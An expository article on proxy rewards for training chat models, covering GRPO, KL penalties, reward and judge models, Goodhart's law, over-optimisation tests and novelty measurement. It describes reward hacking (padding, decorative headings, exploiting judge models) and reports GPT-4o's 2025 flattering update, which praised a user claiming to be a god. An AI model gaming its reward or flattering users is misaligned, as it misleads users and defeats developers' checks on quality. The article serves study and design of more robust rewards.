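# Proxy rewards for chat models: measuring novelty, cost, friction and other signals of response quality

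## How chat models are trained on rewards, and why those rewards are proxies

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Its initial training, on a huge body of text, only makes it good at continuing text. Further training makes it answer questions. A growing share of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a program gives each reply a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies with high rewards more likely.

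Developers want useful replies, but no program computes usefulness, so they train the model on a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for what they want. The score may predict which of two replies a person would prefer, count tokens, or measure how much a reply differs from other replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the best-known method of training chat models on rewards, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Training raises the score, but whatever the score leaves out may improve, stay the same or get worse.

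### One step of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it is a rule that assigns probabilities to replies. At each step the policy writes several replies to one prompt, which differ because the sampling is random. The reward program scores them, and the model gets no correct reply to copy. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better-scored replies more probable and the tokens in worse-scored replies less probable.

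"Better-scored" needs a baseline, since a score of 6 is good among replies that average 5 and poor among replies that average 9. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, replaced that network with the average score of the group, in a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The result for each reply is its group-relative advantage:

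$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of reply $i$ and $G$ is the number of replies in the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 replies per question. Four are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose they score 8, 6, 5 and 1, so that the mean is 5 and the standard deviation 2.55.

| Reply | Score | Score minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
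|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | +3 | +1.18 |
| Second | 6 | +1 | +0.39 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | −4 | −1.57 |

The update makes the first two replies more likely and the fourth less likely, and the third has no effect. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, whether it is padding or part of the sentence that earned the score. Adding ten points to all four scores would not change the advantages, so a bad reply becomes more likely whenever the others in its group are worse, and a group of equal scores produces no update. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures also depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. With three in the denominator instead of four, the standard deviation is 2.94 and the first reply's advantage falls to 1.02.

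Some researchers leave the division out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all replies succeed or nearly all fail, and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the fault with a group that splits seven to one. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the division roughly triples the advantages in such a group, against doubling them in a group that splits four to four, and the lone failure ends up at −2.65. (The average advantage in the lopsided group is still the smaller of the two, so the distortion falls mainly on the odd one out.)

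Dividing by the standard deviation can do more harm when the proxy is finely graded. If four replies have novelty scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, the scores are nearly identical, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then changes the model as much for a difference that is probably noise as it would for a real one.

The algorithm can also change replies in ways the reward does not call for. GRPO divides each reply's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that this gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer even when the reward does not depend on length.

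### The KL penalty

Most developers do not let the policy chase the score without limit. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the model that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. A program estimates it by averaging $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over replies generated by the policy. A reply that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the starting model contributes about 2.3. The penalty is zero when the two models are identical and large when the policy often generates replies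 that the starting model would almost never have generated.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the policy that maximises the whole objective, in which each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. If one reply scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The penalty therefore controls how strongly the policy responds to the reward, but it doesn't correct a reward that scores the wrong reply higher.

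An early experiment fits that reading. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty and found that it acted much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty did not improve quality. They warned that the result might be sensitive to their settings.

According to Lambert, most training on human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026. Training on checkable answers often omits it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, so the policy has to stay close to that text, whereas a rule that checks a mathematical answer works equally well on any text. That seems right for mathematics, but it does not hold for every formula, since a token counter is also exact on any text and still does not measure usefulness. Practice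 does not follow the argument closely either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training runs that used another language model's marks as the reward, without a KL penalty.

### What the designer wants, and what the designer can measure

The Fudan University survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective from the proxy that training optimises. The true objective is the target quality, or what the designer wants from a reply, and nobody observes it. Under the survey's definition, a proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks replies differently than the true objective does.

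The gold score is a more trusted and more expensive measure of the target quality, which the designer uses to check the proxy but does not train on. It could be experts' marks on a sample of replies. Experimenters who need very many gold scores often use a large model instead of experts. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the data for proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to do the same for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. These experiments treat the gold score as the true quality by definition, but in a real project it can also be wrong, though it is more reliable than the proxy.

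An example makes the distinction concrete. A tenant writes that the landlord has kept the deposit and asks how to get it back.

- Reply A is accurate, conventional and long. It goes through the tenancy agreement, the photographs and inventory, a letter with a deadline, and then the dispute scheme or small claims court.
- Reply B is mostly sound and of medium length, and takes an unusual angle: it starts from what the landlord would have to prove, and has the tenant ask for a receipt for every deduction. It skips one deadline.
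- Reply C is short, odd and thin. It tells the tenant to send the landlord an invoice for the deposit, and stops there.

The figures below are invented for illustration. The adviser is someone who handles such disputes for a living.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's mark out of 10 (gold score) | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Novelty, from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tokens in the reply | 700 | 350 | 40 |
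| Further questions the tenant has to ask | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens until the tenant has a full answer | 700 | 600 | 1,200 |

Ranked by novelty, meaning how far a reply differs from a comparison point such as the model's usual answers, C comes first and A last. Ranking by friction, the extra effort a user must spend to get what they wanted, reverses that order. C has the lowest cost if only the tokens in the reply are counted. Over the whole conversation, B has the lowest cost and C the highest.

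These rankings directly affect what the model learns. Suppose the three replies form a group and novelty is the only reward. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives A an advantage of −0.3, B zero and C +0.3, so training makes the model more likely to write replies like C. If the reward is instead minus the number of further questions, the advantages are +1.33, +0.33 and −1.67, and replies like A become more likely.

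Friction happens to give the same ranking as the adviser here, but it would not if A were confidently wrong, because a tenant who believes a wrong answer also asks no further questions. Novelty can also be useful, since a tenant who has already tried the usual steps may need B's approach.

### Three sources of a proxy reward

The simplest source of reward is a formula applied to the text of the reply or the log of the conversation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on rules that checked whether the answer was right and the format correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds a length penalty to the marks from the other model. A reply loses nothing up to 4,096 tokens, then loses reward in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. Formulas take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but each checks only part of a reply's quality. Wang and colleagues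 note that a rule that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

A second source of rewards is a reward model, a model trained on human or user judgements to score replies. It can cover qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula. But DeepSeek did not use reward models to train R1-Zero. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the developers' explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning.

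The third is a judge model, a language model that the developer prompts, without special training, to score or compare replies. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run in which Gemini 3 Flash marked replies against written criteria and its marks served directly as the reward. Judging for fifty training steps cost about 12 dollars. The average mark rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. A check with a different judge was inconclusive. A judge model has its own blind spots, and Wang and colleagues describe its score as one model's approximation of human values, which the policy can learn to exploit.

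Any of the three sources can measure the same quality. Friction, for example, might be a count of rephrased questions in a log, the output of a model trained on such logs, or a judge model's rating of how much a reply leaves the user to do. The choice matters during training because users haven't seen the sampled replies, so logs contain no data on them. One source can also be used to train another. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was trained on labels from a rule that checked answers.

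### Why a learned reward model is still a proxy

It is tempting to treat a model trained on human judgements as if it were human judgement. The way developers build one shows where the two part. Annotators read two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The developer then fits a score $r$ so that the probability of picking $y$ over $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

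The Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will pick the higher-scored reply 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 88% of the time when it leads by two. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

Every stage makes the reward a less accurate measure of response quality. The annotators are usually contractors in a controlled setting, and Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that the method assumes their preferences match those of the eventual users. The number of comparisons is limited, and the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A single score combines the preferences of people with different values. The reward model may also learn features that correlated with approval in the data, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, which are easier to learn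 than whether the advice would get a deposit back. Training then moves the policy towards text unlike anything the annotators saw, where the score is least reliable.

A modest scoring error can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the four replies that scored 8, 6, 5 and 1 really deserved 8, 4, 7 and 1. The mean is still 5, but the update makes the second reply more likely when it should make it less likely, and it doesn't reinforce the third, which it should. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses such reversals by giving less weight to replies whose advantage might have the wrong sign.

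The best-known public case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which made the model extremely flattering. When one user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it answered with admiration. Lambert uses the case to show how preference data can reinforce such replies by giving too much weight to supportiveness or confidence and too little to accuracy.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

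Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold score falls. Detecting it requires measuring both, and researchers have fitted curves to describe how soon it begins.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without the quality the proxy is meant to measure. It can occur in a single reply, early or late in training.

Many authors, including Aouad and colleagues, use the terms interchangeably, but the difference is worth keeping. A policy may learn to add impressive headings that raise the reward model's score but help nobody, while its advice also improves. Adding those headings is reward hacking, even though the gold score is still rising.

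Suppose a developer starts with a model that writes replies like A and trains it with a reward that only penalizes the number of tokens in the reply. At first the adviser's marks may well rise, because the model drops repetition and padding. Then it starts to drop steps that the tenant needs, and the marks fall. The reward still rises as the replies get shorter, so training moves the model toward replies like C.

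In 2022, Skalse and colleagues examined whether any proxy is safe from hacking. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, a proxy is unhackable, except in trivial cases, only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, which nearly requires the proxy to be the target quality itself.

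## Choosing a signal and testing it before full training

Skalse and colleagues showed that almost no proxy is perfectly safe, so a designer has to look for a signal that still tracks the target quality after as much training as the project needs. The designer can identify a bad candidate before full training by thinking it through or by scoring a few thousand sampled replies.

### From a target quality to candidate signals

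The designer first defines the target quality narrowly enough for someone to judge whether a reply has it. "Helpful" is too vague, but the adviser in the deposit example can judge each reply by whether "the tenant could act on this advice today, and the advice is correct." The designer then lists signals that a program could observe and that tend to accompany the quality. For each signal, the designer asks whether it occurs often enough, whether it clearly means something good or bad, and how hard it would be for the policy to produce the signal without the quality.

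Frequency matters because GRPO can't improve the model using a group of replies that all have the same score. If a signal appears in only one reply in 1,000, the scores will be equal in nearly every group. The table applies the three questions to some candidate signals for the deposit advice.

| Signal | Frequent? | Clearly good or bad? | Hard to produce without good advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | Every reply | No, a long reply may be thorough or padded | No, padding is enough |
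| Tenant taps a heart (a signal Meta has trained on) | Rare | Mostly good | No, flattery may earn it too |
| Tenant asks nothing further | Common | No, the tenant may be satisfied or may have given up | No, a confident wrong answer has the same effect |
| Reply states the deadline in the adviser's notes | Every reply to a question with notes | Yes | Fairly, though a reply could list several dates |
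| Tenant later reports getting the deposit back | Very rare, and months late | Yes | Yes |

None of these signals meets every criterion, and the one that is hardest to fake is also the rarest. The last column matters most. A designer can compensate for a signal's rarity by training a reward model to predict it, and can pair an ambiguous signal with a clearer one. But if padding raises the score, training will reinforce it as soon as the policy happens to produce a padded response.

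### Four ways for a good correlation to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any measure that fails as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind such failures, which call for different tests.

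**Regressional.** The proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus noise, so choosing a high score also chooses lucky noise. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, and the noise averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality and the two variances are those of quality and noise. Judge models have noise of this kind. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the developer Anthropic, mark short stories out of 100. Repeated marks for the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the stories' true quality varied just as much, a story that scored 10 points above average would deserve, on average, only 5 of them.

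Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, since the high-scoring stories are still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. This corrects the designer's expectations, but if every score shrinks by the same factor, the ranking stays the same and training proceeds much as before. Averaging several marks per reply, as Ye and Benton did, reduces the noise itself.

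The severity of the effect depends on the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when very large discrepancies between measure and goal are relatively common, optimising the measure can worsen results on the goal. They call this the strong form of the law, and in the weak form further optimisation is useless. A reward model that is slightly wrong about everything may therefore be safer than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives an enormous score to a broken reply.

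In the **extremal** form, the relationship between the signal and quality holds among ordinary replies but fails among extreme ones. Suppose that, among a model's usual answers, those that differ more from the average tend to contain better ideas. If a designer rewards difference, the replies that score highest will be gibberish. The designer may have fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range of replies, or the relationship may change outside that range. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because the change can be sharp.

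A **causal** failure occurs when the proxy and the quality are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the quality. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as evidence of quality, and the policy can then add words without adding information. A designer can check for this with little effort by padding some good replies by hand and scoring them again. If the proxy rises and the gold score doesn't, the policy will be able to raise the proxy by padding too.

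In the **adversarial** case, someone else has a stake in the score. For example, a firm might have its staff tap hearts on every reply that recommends its products. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", in which an incentive creates the behaviour that defeats it. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A policy that learns to write phrases that a judge model scores highly fits this description fairly well, whether or not one calls the policy an agent. Gao and colleagues thought that their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

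### Agreement among replies to the same prompt

The usual first test is to correlate the proxy with the gold score, but the result depends heavily on which replies the designer compares. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Reply 1: proxy / gold | Reply 2: proxy / gold |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 5 miles to kilometres | 9 / 8 | 8 / 9 |
| Get a deposit back | 6 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| Appeal against a tax penalty | 3 / 2 | 2 / 3 |

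The proxy gives the higher score to the worse reply for each of the three prompts, even though the correlation between the two scores over all six replies is 0.92. It is that high only because both scores are higher on easy questions. GRPO removes that difference between prompts when it subtracts each group's mean, so training on this proxy would push the policy toward the worse reply on all three prompts.

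The remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean proxy score from its proxy scores and its mean gold score from its gold scores, then correlate the differences. In the table, this within-prompt correlation is −1.

Real data show a less extreme version of the same problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. The correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores was 0.47 across all replies and 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the gold scores.

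Landesberg also measured how much good the judge did when it picked a reply:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{gold score of the judge's picks} - \text{gold score of random picks}}{\text{gold score of the best replies} - \text{gold score of random picks}}$$

The result was 21%. The judge found the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a blind guess.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both replies the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg had it compare two replies directly, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that had four candidates and counted the tokens used, so it isn't reliably better.

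The choice of test replies can also make a proxy look better than it is. Adding one deliberately bad reply per prompt raised the pooled correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at comparing replies of similar quality. The test set should therefore consist of several replies per prompt, sampled from the model that training will start from. Landesberg tried this on 24 prompts and got a pooled correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. That pilot is far too small to trust the exact figures, but it is the test closest to what GRPO does.

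Calibrating the scores without changing their order raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but left the share of the possible gain recovered almost unchanged. As a rough guide, Landesberg estimates that recovering half the possible gain from choosing among four candidates requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three-quarters requires 0.76. These figures come from one data set whose gold scores are themselves proxies, and Landesberg ran no training experiments.

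### Does agreement predict robustness?

Ye and Benton did run training, and explain why within-prompt agreement should matter. Suppose one update changes each reply's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy. To a first approximation, the expected gold score then changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{gold}} \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,R_{\text{gold}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\,]$$

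where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The three deposit replies from the previous section had gold scores of 9, 7 and 2. Under the novelty reward their advantages were −0.3, 0 and +0.3, so the average product is −0.7 and the update should lower the gold score. Under the friction reward they were +1.33, +0.33 and −1.67, which gives about +3.7. Because the two rewards use different units, Ye and Benton compare proxies by the correlation between proxy and expert advantages, computed for each prompt and averaged over prompts. For the deposit replies it is −0.97 for novelty and almost exactly 1 for friction.

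Three replies are enough to do the arithmetic, but a test needs many more. Ye and Benton found that a clean estimate takes on the order of 1,000 marked samples, and they used 50 or 60 prompts with 16 replies to each.

In the main experiment, the policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which learned to write short stories. The same model acted as the judge that provided the proxy reward, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. The judge's correlation with the expert varied with the rubric it used. Policies trained with the rubrics that agreed best with the expert at the start usually reached a higher expert score before over-optimisation set in. So initial correlation with the expert has some predictive value when the candidates come from the same procedure.

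The correlation was less reliable across different kinds of proxy. A judge prompt with worked examples of marking could match a rubric's correlation and still lead to over-optimisation sooner. The correlation was sometimes positive in later rounds of training even while the expert score fell. A positive correlation on the policy's current replies is weak evidence about the replies it will write after 300 more steps.

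Ye and Benton therefore kept measuring agreement with the expert during training. It declined, and it declined faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. The clearest example came from comparing two reward models trained on the expert's judgements. One learned only the expert's numerical scores. Updating it with new scores restored its agreement each time, but over-optimisation followed within 200 steps. The other also learned to reproduce the expert's written reasoning, and it resisted over-optimisation for much longer. The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and the expert was always a model.

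### Picking the best of many replies

A designer can use best-of-$n$ sampling to see what happens at high proxy scores without training anything. The model writes $n$ replies to a prompt, and the designer records the gold score of the reply with the highest proxy score. Repeating this over a few hundred prompts with $n$ at 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on gives a curve of gold score against $n$. Only the selected replies need gold scores, which limits the scoring work.

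Large values of $n$ are necessary because rare errors seldom appear in small groups. Suppose one reply in a hundred contains a quirk that earns the top proxy score but makes the advice worthless. The proxy picks such a reply whenever the group contains one, which happens about 4% of the time at $n=4$, 47% at $n=64$, and more than 99% at $n=512$. The proxy would therefore look fine if it were tested only at $n=4$.

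*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures how far accuracy at $n=512$ has dropped from its peak at some smaller $n$. It attributes the drop to replies unlike the model's typical output, for which nobody can trust the reward model's estimate. Its proposed remedy is to train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. Where the network predicts badly, the reply is probably unusual, and the method lowers its score. (A designer who wants to reward novelty will notice that this penalises the same replies.)

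Signals tend to score better when tested on single pairs of responses than on whole groups. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents, which are language models that search for evidence and write up what they find. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick the one sound run from among several flawed ones than when they compared it with one flawed run at a time. Some of that drop is expected, because a judge that is right on 80% of independent pairs would be right on five in a row only 33% of the time. But accuracy on groups is still the relevant figure, since a policy in training also produces many competing responses.

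*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing a reward model before deployment with a diagnostic based on how well its highest scores are calibrated. It also requires independent checks of true quality, partly because the diagnostic could help someone exploit a weak reward model.

Best-of-$n$ only selects among replies that the starting model already writes, and no practical choice of $n$ removes this limit. A trick that occurs once in 100,000 replies has about a 0.5% chance of appearing among 512, whereas training can make it common by reinforcing intermediate versions. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, best-of-$n$ is selection rather than intervention, so it can easily miss causal failures.

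### Errors that do harm, and errors that don't

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of a proxy reward's error depends on what the policy already tends to write. Correlation with the gold score doesn't account for this, because it counts a disagreement as bad wherever it occurs.

They studied a simplified policy with one prompt and a fixed set of possible replies. Each reply has a logit, a number from which the policy computes its probability. When the replies share no features, a reply's logit changes at the rate

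$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\,\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose mediocre replies make up 30% of the output and score 0.5 above average, while excellent ones make up 1% and score 1 above average. The mediocre logit grows at 0.15 and the excellent one at 0.01. The excellent replies can then become *less* likely for a while, even though they have the highest score and the reward contains no error at all. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best reply starts out rare enough.

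This leads to a classification of reward errors, which the next table applies to the deposit advice.

| Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A thin reply gets the wrong score, but one still below the policy's average | Usually none |
| A reply that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Little |
| A common, mediocre reply gets a low score | Can speed up learning, because the policy doesn't settle on it |
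| A common, bad reply scores above average but below the best reply | Can slow learning |
| A bad reply scores higher than the best one | Can lead to reward hacking |

In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the correct rewards were 1 for the best reply, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. With these rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre reply and stalled there. When they changed the mediocre reply's reward to −1, a large error by any standard measure, the policy moved directly to the best reply.

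The proof about rare replies covers a limited period of training, and the reply must be exponentially rarer as that period gets longer. A rare exploit may therefore do no harm in a short run but a great deal in a long one.

Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints in each reply. They compared a partial-credit reward, which gave half a point per constraint, with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave a point only if the reply met both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it the easy constraint alone, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with one easy and one hard constraint, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the starting model almost never meets every constraint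 at once, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Before choosing between the two rewards, it is worth sampling the starting model and counting how often it meets each constraint.

The same reasoning suggests a better way to compare reward models. Benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the preferred reply highest. Shang and colleagues' version doesn't count a mistake if all the worse replies still score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and checked which measure predicted the improvement, as scored by another reward model. The new measure usually predicted it better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Benchmark scores may therefore help to shortlist reward models, but they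 can't replace a trial run.

### Testing by optimisation

The most direct test is to train on the proxy for a while and watch the gold score. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, turned this into a method they call reverse reward engineering. They built a reward from simple, readable features, trained on it, and considered the design successful if the gold score, given by a strong reward model, rose with the proxy reward. Whenever the gold score fell, they added a feature to fix the apparent cause.

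The first feature was length, which human judges and reward models tend to favour:

$$\text{LI} = \frac{\text{number of words}}{100}$$

On its own this produced repetition, so they multiplied it by the share of three-word sequences that are unique:

$$\text{RP} = \frac{\text{number of unique trigrams}}{\text{number of trigrams}}$$

"Send the letter send the letter" contains four trigrams, three of them distinct, so it scores 0.75. The ratio detects loops and copied phrases but not reworded repetition of the same point.

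Neither feature depends on the question, and the policy's replies drifted off topic. Kim and Seo added query relevance (QR). An existing retrieval model, Contriever, turns the question and the reply into vectors (embeddings), and QR is their dot product, which is usually higher for texts on similar subjects.

A question such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" doesn't need a long answer at all. For closed questions of this kind the reward drops length and uses answer relevance, AR, the dot product between the reply and a reference answer. The full reward is

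$$\text{RER} = \begin{cases} \text{LI}\cdot\text{RP}\cdot\text{QR} & \text{for open questions} \\ \text{RP}\cdot F(\text{AR}) & \text{for closed questions} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ stretches answer relevance to the same range as the length score. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and agreed with the researchers on about 83% of the 100 that they checked by hand.

Kim and Seo then trained a policy on each version of the reward for up to 5,000 steps, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a KL penalty. Every 500 steps, they had the policy answer 805 test prompts and scored the answers with both the proxy and Starling-RM-34B, at the time one of the strongest open reward models. They trained on two data sets, starting from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for Anthropic-HH and from an existing fine-tuned model for AlpacaFarm.

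With length alone as the reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily while the proxy kept rising. An earlier study by Singhal and colleagues found length surprisingly effective as a reward, but Kim and Seo point out that its runs lasted at most 400 steps. Penalising repetition made the decline much smaller. Adding relevance largely prevented it, and the gold score kept rising on both data sets when the branch for closed questions was also added. Relevance alone failed in much the same way as length.

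| Reward | Rank correlation with gold score, Anthropic-HH | Same, AlpacaFarm | Win rate, AlpacaFarm | Other language tasks, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | – | – | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| LI | −0.66 | −0.58 | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| LI · RP | 0.05 | 0.63 | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| LI · RP · QR | 0.86 | 0.86 | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| RER | 0.99 | 0.97 | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B itself | – | – | 44.0% | 17.3 |

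These correlations compare average scores at successive checkpoints, about ten per run, so they measure whether the two curves rise together and can't be compared with the within-prompt correlations above. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's replies to those of an older OpenAI model. The last column gives word overlap with reference answers on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

In the bottom row, training directly on Starling gave the best win rate but halved the score on other tasks. Some of that loss may only reflect wordiness, since extra words lower the overlap measure, but the gold score evidently doesn't measure something that a designer would care about. Kim and Seo acknowledge that Starling isn't guaranteed to match true quality, and that about 800 general prompts may not represent coding, reasoning or safety.

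Much of the benefit comes from branching on question type. When Kim and Seo assigned question types at random, the score on other tasks fell from 34.9 to 28.4. Adding the features instead of multiplying them lowered the score from 34.9 to 31.4 and made replies about a fifth longer, presumably because a long reply can then make up for being irrelevant.

The features also show that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward works in training. On RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, LI · RP · QR scored 45.4%, below the 52.2% for length alone, though it was far better to train on. The full reward scored 59.5%, against 70.6% for UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model. Yet on AlpacaFarm, training on the full reward gave a win rate of 37.2%, against 34.1% for UltraRM. On Anthropic-HH, training on UltraRM gave the higher win rate.

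Multiplying the features does not make the formula safe. In a made-up example, one reply to the deposit question has 300 words, a trigram ratio of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8. Another is padded to 900 words, which lowers its ratio to 0.6 and its relevance to 0.5.

$$\frac{300}{100}\times 0.9\times 0.8 = 2.16 \qquad\qquad \frac{900}{100}\times 0.6\times 0.5 = 2.70$$

The padded reply scores higher because tripling the length triples the score, while repetition and drift take away only part of the gain. Its relevance would have to fall below 0.4 for it to score lower. Kim and Seo's runs could not have exposed this case, since they capped replies at 512 or 768 tokens, well short of 900 words. A designer who uses the formula for a model that can write much longer replies should repeat the test at the new limit.

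The length of the test matters as much. When Kim and Seo extended training to 10,000 steps on two stronger starting models, the gold score levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger, then fluctuated. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a worse outcome with a more modern proxy. Models were trained on rubric scores for medical questions, and the gold score came from HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical conversations. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy kept rising to 72%, but the gold score had fallen from its peak by step 600, a decline that a 200-step trial would have missed. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

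## Measuring and rewarding novelty

Novelty is relative, so a designer has to decide what a reply should differ from before choosing a formula. It can be compared with other replies to the same prompt, the model's usual replies, the conversation so far, or a body of existing text. A reply can be novel by only some of these standards. For example, Reply B in the deposit example is unusual for a chat model, but a tenant who heard the same idea two turns earlier learns nothing from it.

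### How training makes replies more alike

The usual reason to reward novelty is that other training removes it. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as requests for riddles or recommendations, and sampled ten answers to each from 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 2.88 meaningfully different answers on average, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, gave 6.74, though many were poor. Larger models often repeated themselves more than smaller ones from the same family.

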